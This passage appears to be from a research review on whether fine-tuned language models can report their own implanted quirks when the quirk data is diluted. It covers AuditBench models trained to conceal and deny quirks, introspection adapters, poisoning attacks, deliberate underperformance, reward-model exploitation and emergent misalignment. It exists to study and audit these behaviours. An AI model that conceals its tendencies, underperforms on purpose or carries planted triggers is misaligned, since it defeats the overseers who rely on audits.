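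If that is right, the correlation in the realignment study doesn't require a single internal cause. Training on wrong answers could create one change that makes a model act harmfully and another that makes it call itself harmful, and corrective training could reverse both at different rates. Dilution could also separate them if the part of the change responsible for self-report contributes little to the trained behaviour. Training on filler would then shrink that part, because the quirk examples would do little to reinforce it, while the behaviour remained. This would lead to the same prediction even if the quirk didn't become conditional on the prompt. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by measuring the diluted model's shift on quirk prompts and adding it while the model answers self-report questions. The self-report should return if the shift had only become conditional,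 but not if dilution had changed the content of what the model learned.

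## Half quirk data, half ordinary chat: AuditBench

The AuditBench models come closest to a test of self-report under dilution, although Sheshadri and colleagues built them to compare auditing tools. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on transcripts and others on synthetic documents. Before training the models to conceal the quirk, they measured how often the models confessed to it.

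All the models play PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research. During testing, a system prompt gives the model this identity without mentioning the quirk.

### What the training data contained

For transcript training, the researchers used 6,000 conversations per behaviour and made one pass through them. Half came from scenarios written to test for the quirk, so the nominal quirk share is 50%. The other half began with messages from UltraChat, a public set of chat prompts, and were filler to keep the model's behaviour normal on most inputs.

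The share of training conversations that actually show the quirk depends on the quirk. The researchers had a Claude model play PRISM-4 with instructions to display the quirk where relevant, and they appear to have kept those instructions in place for the ordinary conversations. A model told to flatter every user will also do so in ordinary conversations, so the share for flattery should be close to 100%. For narrow quirks it should be below 50%, because the scenarios included borderline cases in which the quirk should not appear. One quirk, for example, is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Conversations with other users teach the model when not to show that quirk, much as the English examples did for Kutsyk and Zieliński's French-answering model.

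The synthetic documents had no filler. For each behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering the quirk in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts. It was instructed to spell out the quirk in every fact. A smaller Claude model then expanded this material into 40,000 documents.

Both datasets also discouraged confession to some extent. The model playing PRISM-4 had instructions to deny the quirk if confronted, and the fictional account had to mention that PRISM-4 does not admit to it. It is unclear how many conversations contain a denial, but even the earliest confession rates come from models that may have been trained on some denials.

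### How often the models confessed

Sheshadri and colleagues define a confession as a model describing its actual quirk in reply to a prompt unrelated to the quirk. They used 50 prompts held out of training. Some ask what the model is optimizing for that users don't know about, or what its creators would not want the user to know. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a description of the true quirk, judged whether the model had mentioned or discussed it in each answer rather than only showing it.

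This is a harder test than the one Betley and colleagues gave their risk-seeking models, because the prompts don't hint at the quirk's subject. A model might correctly answer whether it flatters people but not mention flattery when asked about a hidden agenda. The scoring is lenient in one respect, though, because the judge is told to check only whether the answer mentions the quirk. A denial that names the quirk could therefore count as a confession.

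Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, before concealment training, the transcript models confessed on about 9% of the prompts and the document models on about 51%. All the document models confessed frequently. Most of the transcript models did not confess reliably, so a few behaviours probably account for much of the 9%. They write that their models often confess readily at this stage, which fairly describes the document models but not most of the transcript models.

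Some of the transcript models confessed when the researchers wrote the first words of the answer for them, a technique called prefilling. One prefill imitates a debugging log and stops just before naming the model's primary directive. These models could evidently describe a quirk that they rarely mentioned when asked, so the 9% understates what they could report. Introspection adapters, which researchers later applied to AuditBench models, are another way to draw out such descriptions.

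The low rate among transcript models is weak evidence that filler reduces self-report. Sheshadri and colleagues report no models trained on the 3,000 quirk conversations alone, so there is no undiluted rate to compare it with. That rate might also have been low, because the prompts are hard and the data may contain denials.

Some models confessed even though the assistant in the transcripts had instructions never to acknowledge the quirk. Sheshadri and colleagues call the 9% a surprising demonstration of introspection. The constant-vector explanation can simply explain confessions to a quirk such as flattery. The filler probably shows flattery too, so training on it does not penalise a constant shift. The filler should penalise the shift for a narrow quirk, but at a 50% share it may not remove the shift completely. The number of examples may also help, since 3,000 conversations is about ten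 times as many as Betley and colleagues used for risk. If this account is right, models with quirks that apply everywhere should confess more often than models with narrow quirks. However, some of those quirks are also easier to guess. An untrained model might call itself too flattering, but it is unlikely to claim by chance that it hides coded messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

### Why the document models do not show the effect of filler

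AuditBench doesn't establish that dilution makes models confess less often. The document models had no filler and confessed more than five times as often as the others, but AuditBench covers only two of the four combinations of training format and filler needed to isolate the effect of dilution.

| | No filler | Equal amount of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | No result | About 9% |
| Documents | About 51% | No result |

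The two results differ in the kind of training data as well as in the filler. The documents describe the quirk explicitly and attribute it to PRISM-4, and the system prompt tells the model it is PRISM-4. To confess, the model only has to recall what it has read about PRISM-4. A model trained on transcripts has only seen the quirk displayed in conversations, so it must produce the description itself. Both count as self-report, but an auditor looking for tendencies from ordinary training is mainly interested in the second ability, because nobody will have written documents describing an unnoticed tendency.

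The amount of training differs too. The researchers trained on eight examples at a time and used each example once, so a document model received 5,000 updates and a transcript model 750. They also did not match the two kinds of model on how often they expressed their quirks. They measured this by running 50 scenarios per model and counting those in which a judge scored the quirk at 5 or more out of 10. Every model showed its quirk more often than untrained Llama did, which confirms that the training worked but does not show whether the document models learned their quirks more strongly than the transcript models.

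An experimenter could fill in the table by training some models on the 3,000 quirk conversations without filler, and others on the documents mixed with an equal amount of generic text. Comparing models within each row would isolate the filler's effect. The experimenter couldn't use the released models for this, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained all of them to conceal their quirks. The more effective of their two methods reduced confessions to about 1% in transcript models and 2% in document models. But the original training data are public, so an experimenter could repeat the first stage of training and leave out the concealment stage.

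### How often untrained Llama confesses

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, measured false confessions by asking Llama 3.3 70B and two newer Qwen models 40 direct questions about each of four AuditBench traits. None of the three models had been trained to have these traits, so every confession was false.

| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
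|---|---|---|---|
| Invents citations on AI safety | 20% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Withholds information that could lead to harm to animals | 20% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback | 20% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Promotes itself | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

As an invented example, suppose that a Llama model trained to fabricate citations admits this on 60% of direct questions, and a diluted version admits it on 30%. Judged by the raw rates, dilution cut self-report by half. Subtracting the 20% false-confession rate leaves 40% and 10%, a loss of three quarters. For a Qwen model with the same raw rates, the correction would be only 2.5 points, and 48% of the self-report would remain after dilution.

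The correction is uncertain because the baseline comes from only 40 questions about citations, 8 of which produced confessions from Llama. If the questions are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%. If the true rate were 30%, the correction would leave the diluted model in the example with no self-report. An experiment that relies on this baseline needs many more than 40 questions per trait.

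Subtracting these rates from the AuditBench results would wrongly suggest that the transcript models, at 9%, confessed less than an untrained model. Cooney and colleagues named the trait in their questions, so the model only had to agree. In the AuditBench test, the model had to name the quirk itself, which should produce far fewer false confessions. The right baseline would be untrained Llama's answers to the same 50 prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues describe such a baseline for behaviour but not for confessions.

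Llama's claims about itself can also be unstable. When asked yes/no questions, the untrained model said that it had a hidden objective but denied having a secret objective. Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. An admission would have been correct for the trained model on 11 of the questions. It made three such admissions, while untrained Llama made four, all false. Subtracting the untrained model's rate changes the trained model's raw report rate of 27% to −9 percentage points.

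Fine-tuning can also make false confessions more common. Cooney and colleagues asked 11 questions about deliberate underperformance and related behaviour. Llama without fine-tuning made three false confessions. Other researchers had trained five Llama models to underperform, and one of these made seven, including a claim that its training had taught it to attack humanity. For that model, subtracting the rate for Llama without fine-tuning would have left many false confessions in the total.

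Cooney and colleagues argue that Llama 3.3 70B has limited ability to introspect, and that AuditBench verifies only behaviour, not whether a model has any internal belief about its quirk. If they are right, the transcript models' low confession rate may be mostly due to the choice of base model. A dilution experiment on Llama could then start with so little self-report that any further loss would be hard to detect. The two Qwen models would give a cleaner baseline, though their low false-confession rates do not show that they would report a real quirk.

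### The objection that the models are damaged

A model damaged by fine-tuning might fail to describe itself for reasons unrelated to dilution. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note on two to three weeks of exploratory work, raises this concern about AuditBench and other collections of model organisms. The research group compared model organisms with the models they came from. Most kept their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but got worse at following instructions and predicting ordinary web text. Their preferences between outcomes also became less consistent.

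The group found two more specific problems in AuditBench models based on Qwen. One model, trained to defer to users, used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model, and sometimes produced meaningless fragments in place of reasoning. Models trained on documents also brought up their training data unprompted. Without a system prompt, 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt. About half of that 41%, or roughly 3% of all completions, also restated the quirk as documented fact.

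One AuditBench author replied in the comments that the team had deliberately trained the models without reasoning and had given Qwen a new chat format with no reasoning markers, which probably explained the broken reasoning. The author added that the team had made little use of the Qwen models and that its core results came from Llama. Another commenter found most of the other evidence weak too, since instruction-tuned models need not be good at predicting web text, and a model trained to be poetic or flattering may well follow precise instructions less closely. This commenter thought it fairer to say that the quirks were too salient for models meant to challenge auditors.

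The reply deals well with the broken reasoning, and it matters that the confession rates of 9% and 51% come from Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues' own checks on Llama are moderately reassuring. Three document models with concealment training kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance on four instruction-following tests, but they sometimes went off topic or invented facts about PRISM-4, such as its number of parameters. The checks did not cover the transcript models or any model before concealment training.

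The missing reasoning markers do not explain why models recite their training documents, and a quirk that comes up too readily makes self-description harder to measure. A document model that brings up its quirk whatever the prompt will sometimes do so when asked about itself, and the AuditBench judge would count that as a confession, so some of the 51% may be recitation. An experimenter could estimate how much by asking the same model about unrelated subjects and counting how often it mentions the quirk. The transcript models had no documents to recite, so recitation is less likely to have inflated their 9%, but general damage to the models could still have lowered it. Training a model on the filler alone would not reveal damage caused by the quirk data, but the experimenter could look for it by checking whether the quirky model still correctly answers ordinary questions about itself, such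 as which languages it can write in.

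## Quirks in a small minority of examples: the introspection adapter models

In the AuditBench transcript models, half the training conversations came from scenarios written for the quirk. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller share for some of the models in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained 682 model organisms with known quirks, in eight categories, to build an introspection adapter, a small set of added weights that makes any fine-tuned version of a model describe what it has learned. For 100 of these models, at most 15% of the training examples show the quirk. For another 56, the training data mixes a harmful quirk with ordinary answers and, in most cases, harmless quirks. These models are the closest existing work to a dilution experiment that also measures self-report, although they were not trained to study dilution.

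### The rare-quirk models

Each of the 100 "rare quirk" models has its own quirk, such as opening every statement with a made-up time of day and imaginary weather. The researchers took prompts from a public collection of conversations and had a Qwen model answer them. They instructed it to show the quirk in some answers and left out that instruction for the rest. Two Claude models then checked the answers, and the researchers discarded any that were meant to show the quirk but didn't, along with any quirky answers that named it. Unlike the AuditBench document models, a rare-quirk model therefore can't learn a description of its quirk from the data.

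Each dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 6% to 15%, or 600 to 1,500, show the quirk. That is far more than the 32 examples from which Betley and colleagues' risk-seeking models learned and reported their preference. If a rare-quirk model fails to show its quirk, the filler is therefore a more likely cause than a shortage of quirk examples, although some quirks are surely harder to learn than risk-seeking.

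The filler also changes what the model should learn. The quirky and ordinary answers appear to respond to prompts from the same pool, so the prompt is of little or no use in predicting which kind of answer will follow. A model that fitted these data perfectly would show its quirk at random in 6% to 15% of its answers. A low expression rate is therefore consistent with the training data and doesn't mean that the model learned the quirk weakly. If the quirky examples had all concerned one subject, such as cooking, the model could have learned to show the quirk every time cooking came up.

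If context can't separate a quirk from the filler, the constant-vector explanation predicts that expression and reporting weaken together. The rare quirks are close to such a case, but reports of them could still disappear while expression stayed at the level the model learned from the data. This is possible because a language model writes one token at a time and can use what it has already written. It could give a quirky opening a 10% chance and then, once an answer has begun with a time and a mention of drizzle, keep the quirk up to the end. The shift towards the quirk would then depend on the first words of the answer and would usually be absent when someone asked the model about its habits.

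### Models that never showed their quirk

Shenoy and colleagues tested how often each training model showed its quirk on held-out prompts and found that the rates varied widely. The rare category had a larger share of models that never showed their quirk, especially among those based on Qwen3-14B. If one of these models says it has no unusual habits, it may be right, so its answer is not evidence of a failure of self-knowledge.

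A test can also miss a quirk that a model has. A model that shows its quirk in 6% of answers will show it in none of 20 answers about 29% of the time. Language models often run at a temperature below 1, which can make this worse because it makes likely words more likely and unlikely words rarer. If a single token decides whether the answer takes up the quirk, a 10% chance at temperature 1 becomes about 4% at temperature 0.7. An ordinary test of expression could easily record zero for a model that had learned its data well.

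Shenoy and colleagues kept these models when they trained their adapters, so the adapters learned to attribute quirks to models that had never been seen to show them. To check whether this hurt the adapters, they trained three for Qwen3-14B with and without the rare-quirk models that had scored zero, and found no clear difference. If those models had learned nothing, including them would have rewarded the adapter for making things up, which might have lowered its accuracy. The result is only weak evidence that the models had learned something, because a modest number of bad labels among several hundred models may be too few to matter.

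### Harmful quirks among distractors

The 56 models in the "obscured malign" category each have a harmful quirk, such as trying to build unhealthy emotional ties with the user. Twenty of these quirks appear only on certain tasks, and the other 36 can appear anywhere. Most of the models also have one or two distractors, which are harmless quirks unrelated to the harmful one. The models fall into four groups of 14.

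| Group | Harmful quirk | Distractors | Ordinary answers | Total examples if 2,000 show the harmful quirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | None | 25% | About 2,700 |
| 2 | 38% | 37% (one quirk) | 25% | About 5,300 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% (one quirk) | 50% | 8,000 |
| 4 | 25% | 50% (two quirks) | 25% | 8,000 |

The researchers used at most 2,000 examples of the harmful quirk per model. When they had that many, the number of quirk examples stayed constant while their share fell from 75% to 25%, much as in the design that keeps every quirk example and adds filler. Some datasets were far smaller, with as few as 517 examples in total. The researchers trained models with fewer than 2,000 examples for four passes through the data and the others for two.

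Each group also has a different set of harmful quirks. If the models in group 4 reported their quirks less often than those in group 1, the larger amount of other data might be the reason, or group 4's quirks might be harder to describe. With only 14 models in each group, a few such quirks could produce a sizeable difference.

Unlike ordinary filler, distractors give the model something else to report about itself. Suppose a model has three quirks, one of them harmful, and names one at random whenever someone asks about its unusual habits. It will name the harmful quirk in only a third of its answers, even though it could describe all three. Shenoy and colleagues saw something similar in a model that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose and had given distractors to confuse investigators. With an introspection adapter attached, the model often named the distractors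 alongside or instead of the underperformance, especially when asked about quirks in general rather than problematic behaviour. A fair test would therefore score each quirk separately and include some questions about harmful behaviour.

### How the adapter learns to draw out reports

Let *M* be the original model, Δᵢ the LoRA adapter that gives model *i* its quirk, and *A* the introspection adapter. At each training step, the researchers pick several quirky models and ask each some general questions, such as whether it has unusual characteristics that appear only for certain prompts. They hold *M* and Δᵢ fixed and adjust *A* to minimise

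*L*(*A*) = −E[log *p*(*y* | *x*; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*)]

where *x* is the question, *y* is a first-person description of quirk *i*, and E is the average over models and questions. The same *A* has to produce a different description for each model. It can do so by drawing on whatever Δᵢ changed, or by memorising the quirks of the training models and learning to recognise which model it is attached to. The second solution would fail on new quirks, so the researchers test the adapter on models whose quirks it has never seen.

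A second stage is meant to reduce invented reports. The researchers set aside 10% of the quirks during the first stage, have the adapter describe the models with those quirks, and use a language model to score each description from 1 to 10. They train the adapter to prefer descriptions that score at least 7 over ones that score at least 2 points lower. They also train it to prefer true descriptions over descriptions of unrelated quirks.

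### Spontaneous and elicited reports

A model gives a spontaneous report when simply asked, while an elicited report needs further help, such as an introspection adapter or the prefilled answers that drew confessions from some AuditBench transcript models. Dilution could reduce spontaneous reports but leave elicited ones intact. The model would then still hold the information, and an auditor with the right tool could recover it. If both kinds of report disappeared while the quirk remained, the auditor would have to watch the behaviour or use outside tools.

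Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3 and tested the models on quirks that were not in the adapters' training data. Without an adapter, the models described their quirks less than 10% of the time at every size. With one, the rate was 37.7% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 77.3% for the largest, with 14 billion. The larger models evidently contained information about their quirks, but without an adapter they were no more likely than small ones to report it.

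But this test used five categories and left out both the rare quirks and the models with distractors. In the plain "quirk" category, for example, roughly 75% to 80% of the training examples show the quirk. Spontaneous reports were thus scarce even with little dilution, which leaves almost no room to observe a decline, as with the AuditBench transcript models. The risk-seeking GPT-4o models would be a better starting point.

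Very small adapters also work to some extent, which supports the idea that the information is already in the model. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues replaced the full adapter with a single vector added at one layer, which raised reporting 2.38-fold over models without an adapter. A rank-1 adapter on one layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. The vector is the same for every model and can't contain a list of their individual quirks, so when it helps different models name different quirks, what they report has to come mostly from the models.

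The 2.38-fold increase is probably smaller than it sounds. If the starting rate was below 10%, as in the comparison of model sizes, the vector raised it to less than 24%. A vector could also gain some correct answers by making every model claim a type of behaviour common in the collection, such as giving unsafe advice. The figure pools all eight categories, so it does not show how well the vector worked on rare quirks.

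The researchers also examined the activations of one Qwen3-14B model that adds a caution label to every sentence. They used the logit lens, which translates activations at intermediate layers into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. When they asked the model about itself without an adapter, words related to the quirk appeared in the middle layers and faded before the last ones. With a rank-1 adapter, the words persisted to the end and the model named its quirk. This evidence covers a single quirk and relies on an outside tool to interpret the activations. Nobody has reported the same comparison for a quirk diluted to 10%, but it could show whether dilution weakens the signal in the middle layers or only makes it fade sooner.

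How well an adapter elicits quirks depends on its own training as well as on the model it is attached to. Adapters drew out the quirks of misaligned AuditBench models 25.6% of the time on average when their training mix included benign role-play models, such as a safety-minded medical expert, and 40.5% of the time when it did not. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on so many harmless models biased the adapter toward harmless answers. A dilution experiment should therefore use one fixed adapter throughout, trained on none of the models under study, diluted or undiluted. An adapter trained on diluted quirks might learn to amplify faint traces of them, which would hide the effect the experimenter wanted to measure.

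The best of these adapters produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, even though the models were trained to conceal their quirks. An automated investigator that could use this adapter identified the quirk 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. *LoRAcles* (2026) also claims the best results on AuditBench. Its method uses language models that read a LoRA adapter's weights and answer questions about them, so it is an outside tool rather than a form of self-report.

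Another set of models had even fewer examples of the harmful behaviour. To imitate a covert attack on a company's fine-tuning service, the researchers trained nine Llama models first on 20,000 harmless examples that taught them a cipher, then on 317 examples that answered harmful requests in that cipher. The harmful examples made up about 1.6% of the distinct examples. With the introspection adapter, the models described their willingness to comply in 7% to 28% of answers. When a program condensed each model's answers into five guesses, the guesses included the right one 57.8% of the time. The harmful examples came last and the models saw them three times, so this differs from scattering them through the data. Allowing five guesses also makes success easier, and in an example that Shenoy and colleagues print, the top guess is a behaviour that the adapter often makes up.

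### The missing rates for diluted quirks

Shenoy and colleagues do not state separate report rates for the rare quirks or the distractor models, with or without an adapter. They chart some results by category and note that the second training stage helped the distractor models more than most. Their text also gives no average expression rate for either category. Without both rates for the same models, we cannot tell whether self-report faded faster than behaviour.

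Two pooled figures allow a rough guess at the elicited rate. On Qwen3-14B, an adapter trained on the five less diluted categories reached 77.3% on held-out quirks, and an adapter trained on those five plus the rare and distractor categories reached 64.4%. Suppose that the second adapter still managed 77.3% on the original five and that the test sets had the same proportions as the full collection. The five categories contain 498 models and the other two 156, so the average rate for the two would be

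(654 × 64.4% − 498 × 77.3%) / 156 ≈ 23%

Weighting the seven categories equally gives 32%. Either figure would mean that adapters can still get models to report some diluted quirks, but far fewer than undiluted ones. The estimate is fragile because the two tests may have used different held-out models, and adding categories may have changed the adapter's performance on the original five. Even if the estimate is right, some of the failures to report a quirk would come from models that never showed it.

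Yes/no questions may be a more sensitive test, because a model might still recognise a quirk when dilution has left it unable to name it. In one experiment on Llama, the researchers trained an adapter on six categories, including the rare quirks, and mixed in yes/no questions such as whether the model has a particular behaviour. The adapter learned to answer these with more than 90% accuracy. Yes/no questions also make false confessions easy to count, because an experimenter can ask every model about every other model's quirk.

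### Quirks that were there before the adapter

Developers usually want to know about tendencies that a model acquired in its original training, but an introspection adapter learns from the differences among many fine-tuned versions of that model. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether it can also reveal a quirk that all the versions share. They took two AuditBench models that never disclosed their quirks when asked directly. One praises the work of Anthropic researchers, and the other hardcodes the expected results of impossible programming tests. For each model, they fine-tuned further versions with other quirks, trained an adapter to report only the added quirks, and then attached the adapter to the original AuditBench model.

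The models reported their original quirks in 8% and 10% of answers. When the researchers instead added the same quirks to a model after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. They were surprised that the adapter worked at all when the quirk came first, since it had repeatedly seen the shared quirk during training and had never been rewarded for mentioning it. That could also explain the lower rates. The quirk's share of the training data doesn't account for this difference, so the drop reflects a separate obstacle to getting models to report tendencies they acquired in ordinary training. An experimenter who spread examples of a quirk through early training and then trained an adapter on the resulting model would face both obstacles and might attribute their combined effect to dilution.

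The size of the drop is uncertain because it is based on only two quirks. These adapters were also trained on just two categories and without the second training stage, so a better adapter might narrow the gap.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, moved closer to ordinary training by studying changes that nobody had deliberately implanted. They collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, many made for purposes unrelated to safety, and used 1,523 test prompts to measure how readily each complied with harmful requests compared with the model it came from. They then trained adapters to make the models state whether they had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as violence or cybercrime. The adapters worked to some extent on models and categories not used in their training.

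The training data contains no examples of these side effects, so they may be the most diluted tendencies on which anyone has tested an adapter. But the adapter's answers are much coarser than a description of a quirk. An adapter might learn that models fine-tuned for a certain kind of task usually become riskier, and report this without any information about the particular model's behaviour.

Yoshida and colleagues also changed the adapter's design. At each layer, their adapter receives the output of the original weights and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs, and it rescales each to a standard size. Halving the fine-tuning change while keeping its direction would therefore leave the rescaled input almost the same. If dilution mainly shrinks a quirk's trace, it should affect this design less than an ordinary adapter. The design outperformed ordinary adapters on average, but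 Yoshida and colleagues did not test it on quirks that made up different shares of the training data.

### The objection that adapters invent quirks

Introspection adapters often make models claim quirks that they don't have. Shenoy and colleagues list this as their method's first limitation and say it is especially pronounced when they attach the adapter to the original model, which then reports many behaviours from the adapter's training set. They also note that their main measure counts only correct reports, not the false ones an auditor would have to sort through.

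Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a released adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, one of them a control without a hidden quirk. Of all the answers, 59% described a distinctive behaviour that the model had not learned. For two of the quirks, at least 99% of the answers confidently described a made-up behaviour. One of these quirks was answering in French in response to a hidden marker. But for a model that inserts French phrases into English answers, the adapter found the quirk with every question. Kutsyk and Zieliński suspect that the adapter had been trained on data for the French-phrase quirk, though they could not confirm it.

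For the French-phrase quirk, changing only the settings of the LoRA fine-tuning that implanted it took the adapter from near-perfect results to almost no success. This complicates using adapters to study dilution, because adding filler usually means training longer or changing the learning rate, and either could change how well the adapter works on a model without changing what the model has learned.

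Invented reports raise the report rate only for quirks that are easy to guess, such as playing down safety risks. For a quirk as odd as imaginary weather, they mostly replace correct reports. When Shenoy and colleagues looked for claims of deliberate underperformance, the adapter produced them in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform deliberately and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that did not. The rare quirks are therefore better for this test than the harmful ones.

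*who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes a small set of experiments that steered the released quirky Llama models with vectors representing roles, such as a spy or a comedian. The experimenters had expected the spy vector to suppress reports of quirks, but it matched the introspection adapter's detection rate. If a vector made without any information about quirks can do this, the adapter's success can't depend entirely on memorised descriptions. However, the scoring may have been generous. One model's quirk was to structure explanations as a circular journey, and with the spy vector it said that its explanations return to their starting point, which many assistants might say of themselves.

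When the same experimenters started the models' answers with openings that falsely presupposed a quirk, the models with adapters went on to confess to quirks they did not have. Models without an adapter did the same, so the result is only weak evidence about adapters in particular. It does mean that experimenters should be careful with prefilled answers when they elicit reports from diluted models.

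### Adapters made from the model's own training data

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose an alternative that trains a new adapter for each audited model and needs no collection of model organisms. They record the model's activations at the end of up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data and an equal number of neutral prompts. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that should represent the learned behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. They also add a term to the training objective to keep the model describing the behaviour in plain English, because it may otherwise start to perform the behaviour, for example by answering in French.

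On the same eight models, this method found the target behaviour with 66% of the questions on average, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. A question counted as successful if at least one of five answers was correct. The method invented behaviours in 29% of its answers, compared with 59% for the adapter. Independent raters found a smaller difference, with the adapter inventing behaviours 1.3 to 1.7 times as often. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. An auditor who has the data could look for the quirk there directly, though the adapter sometimes also revealed that a model had generalised beyond its examples.

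The quirk shares in these experiments ranged from about 30% to 100%, and the method may not work at much lower ones. With a quirk share *q*, the average difference is

*v* = *q* · *v*(quirk) + (1 − *q*) · *v*(filler)

where *v*(quirk) and *v*(filler) are the average differences between each kind of training prompt and the neutral prompts. In the French-answering model, the filler came from the same collection as the neutral prompts, so *v*(filler) should be small and *v* should still point towards the quirk. If the filler comes from elsewhere and makes up 90% of the data, *v* may mostly represent how the two collections of prompts differ.

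The rare-quirk data would be harder still, because the method reads activations at the end of the prompt, and in those data the prompt hardly predicts whether the answer will be quirky. Reading activations during the quirky answers instead might recover a usable direction, but someone would first have to identify those answers.

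## Fewer, more varied examples and how ordinary training spreads a tendency

### Share against number

A quirk share of 10% can mean 400 examples or 4,000, depending on the size of the training mixture. For hidden triggers, the number seems to matter far more than the share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents to plant a trigger whatever the size of the training set. The paper reports the same pattern for fine-tuning.

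This result may be most likely to hold for quirks with a trigger. Ordinary documents rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them hardly penalises the model for responding to it. This fits the simple model of a constant shift, in which the share of quirk examples stops mattering once the model can separate quirk prompts from filler. The share should matter more for a quirk that can turn up in any conversation, because ordinary documents can penalise it.

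### Bad examples mixed with good ones

Several experiments on emergent misalignment have varied the share of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) always fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, so lowering the share of bad examples also lowered their number. They tested the models on 44 prompts that might bring out harmful answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong (1,500 examples), but with insecure code it took 75% (4,500 examples).

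In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat rather than with secure code. They asked the model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, first alone and then with a system prompt telling it to format its answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, Python format |
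|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When one in every ten training examples was ordinary chat, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. With the Python format, however, GPT-4o was nearly as misaligned when quirk examples made up 20% of the mixture as when they made up 90%. Both results are close to what the simple model predicts when filler and quirk examples look different. The same reasoning suggests that self-report would fade on questions that look like ordinary chat, but neither study measured self-report in its mixtures.

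In one of the two studies, 75% insecure code was enough to cause misalignment on plain questions, while in the other 90% was not. They used different code, questions and graders, so the comparison is rough, but the filler probably explains the difference. The first study's filler was secure code, which answers the same kind of request as insecure code, so the model couldn't use the request to tell when to misbehave. The second study's filler was chat, which is easy to tell apart from code. Bad advice falls in between, since a request for financial advice looks much like any other chat. When Minder and colleagues added ordinary chat to bad financial, medical or sports advice, the models stayed misaligned on general questions.

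Even when filler has the same form as the quirk examples, training can confine the behaviour to certain contexts if some feature of the content distinguishes the two. Dubiński and colleagues wrote 6,000 recipes, 10% to 30% of them for fish dishes, in which only the fish dishes contained poison. None of the models trained on these recipes gave misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 0% of the time to one who was bored on a road trip. An experimenter who tested only general prompts would have concluded that dilution had removed the behaviour.

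An outside tool detected the bad data at a lower proportion than the behavioural tests did. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues split GPT-4o's activations into many separate features, one of which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. That feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The only text resembling self-report in their study comes from reasoning models trained without dilution, which sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

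Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes closest to testing self-report at a low share. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions, about 3% of the total, with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When asked for its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Without the format, they found nothing unusual. A small share can therefore change what a model says about itself, at least when the question contains the cue. But answering personal questions in character is very close to the trained behaviour, and without an undiluted version for comparison, we can't tell whether the 31% is a decline.

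### Which examples and which subjects

A post by Rosser and Lee on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, allows a rough comparison of share and number. A model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary chats gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. To compare methods for tracing a behaviour to its training data, Rosser and Lee then removed half of the 12,000 examples in different ways and trained again. The better methods removed more of the financial advice.

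| How they chose what to remove | Bad examples left | Chats left | Share of bad examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 6,000 | 50% | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 3,019 | 50% | 13.9% |
| Comparing activations | 1,942 | 4,058 | 32% | 6.1% |
| Estimating influence from gradients | 1,751 | 4,249 | 29% | 12.2% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 1,417 | 4,583 | 24% | 2.7% |
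| Language model as judge | 163 | 5,837 | 3% | 0% |

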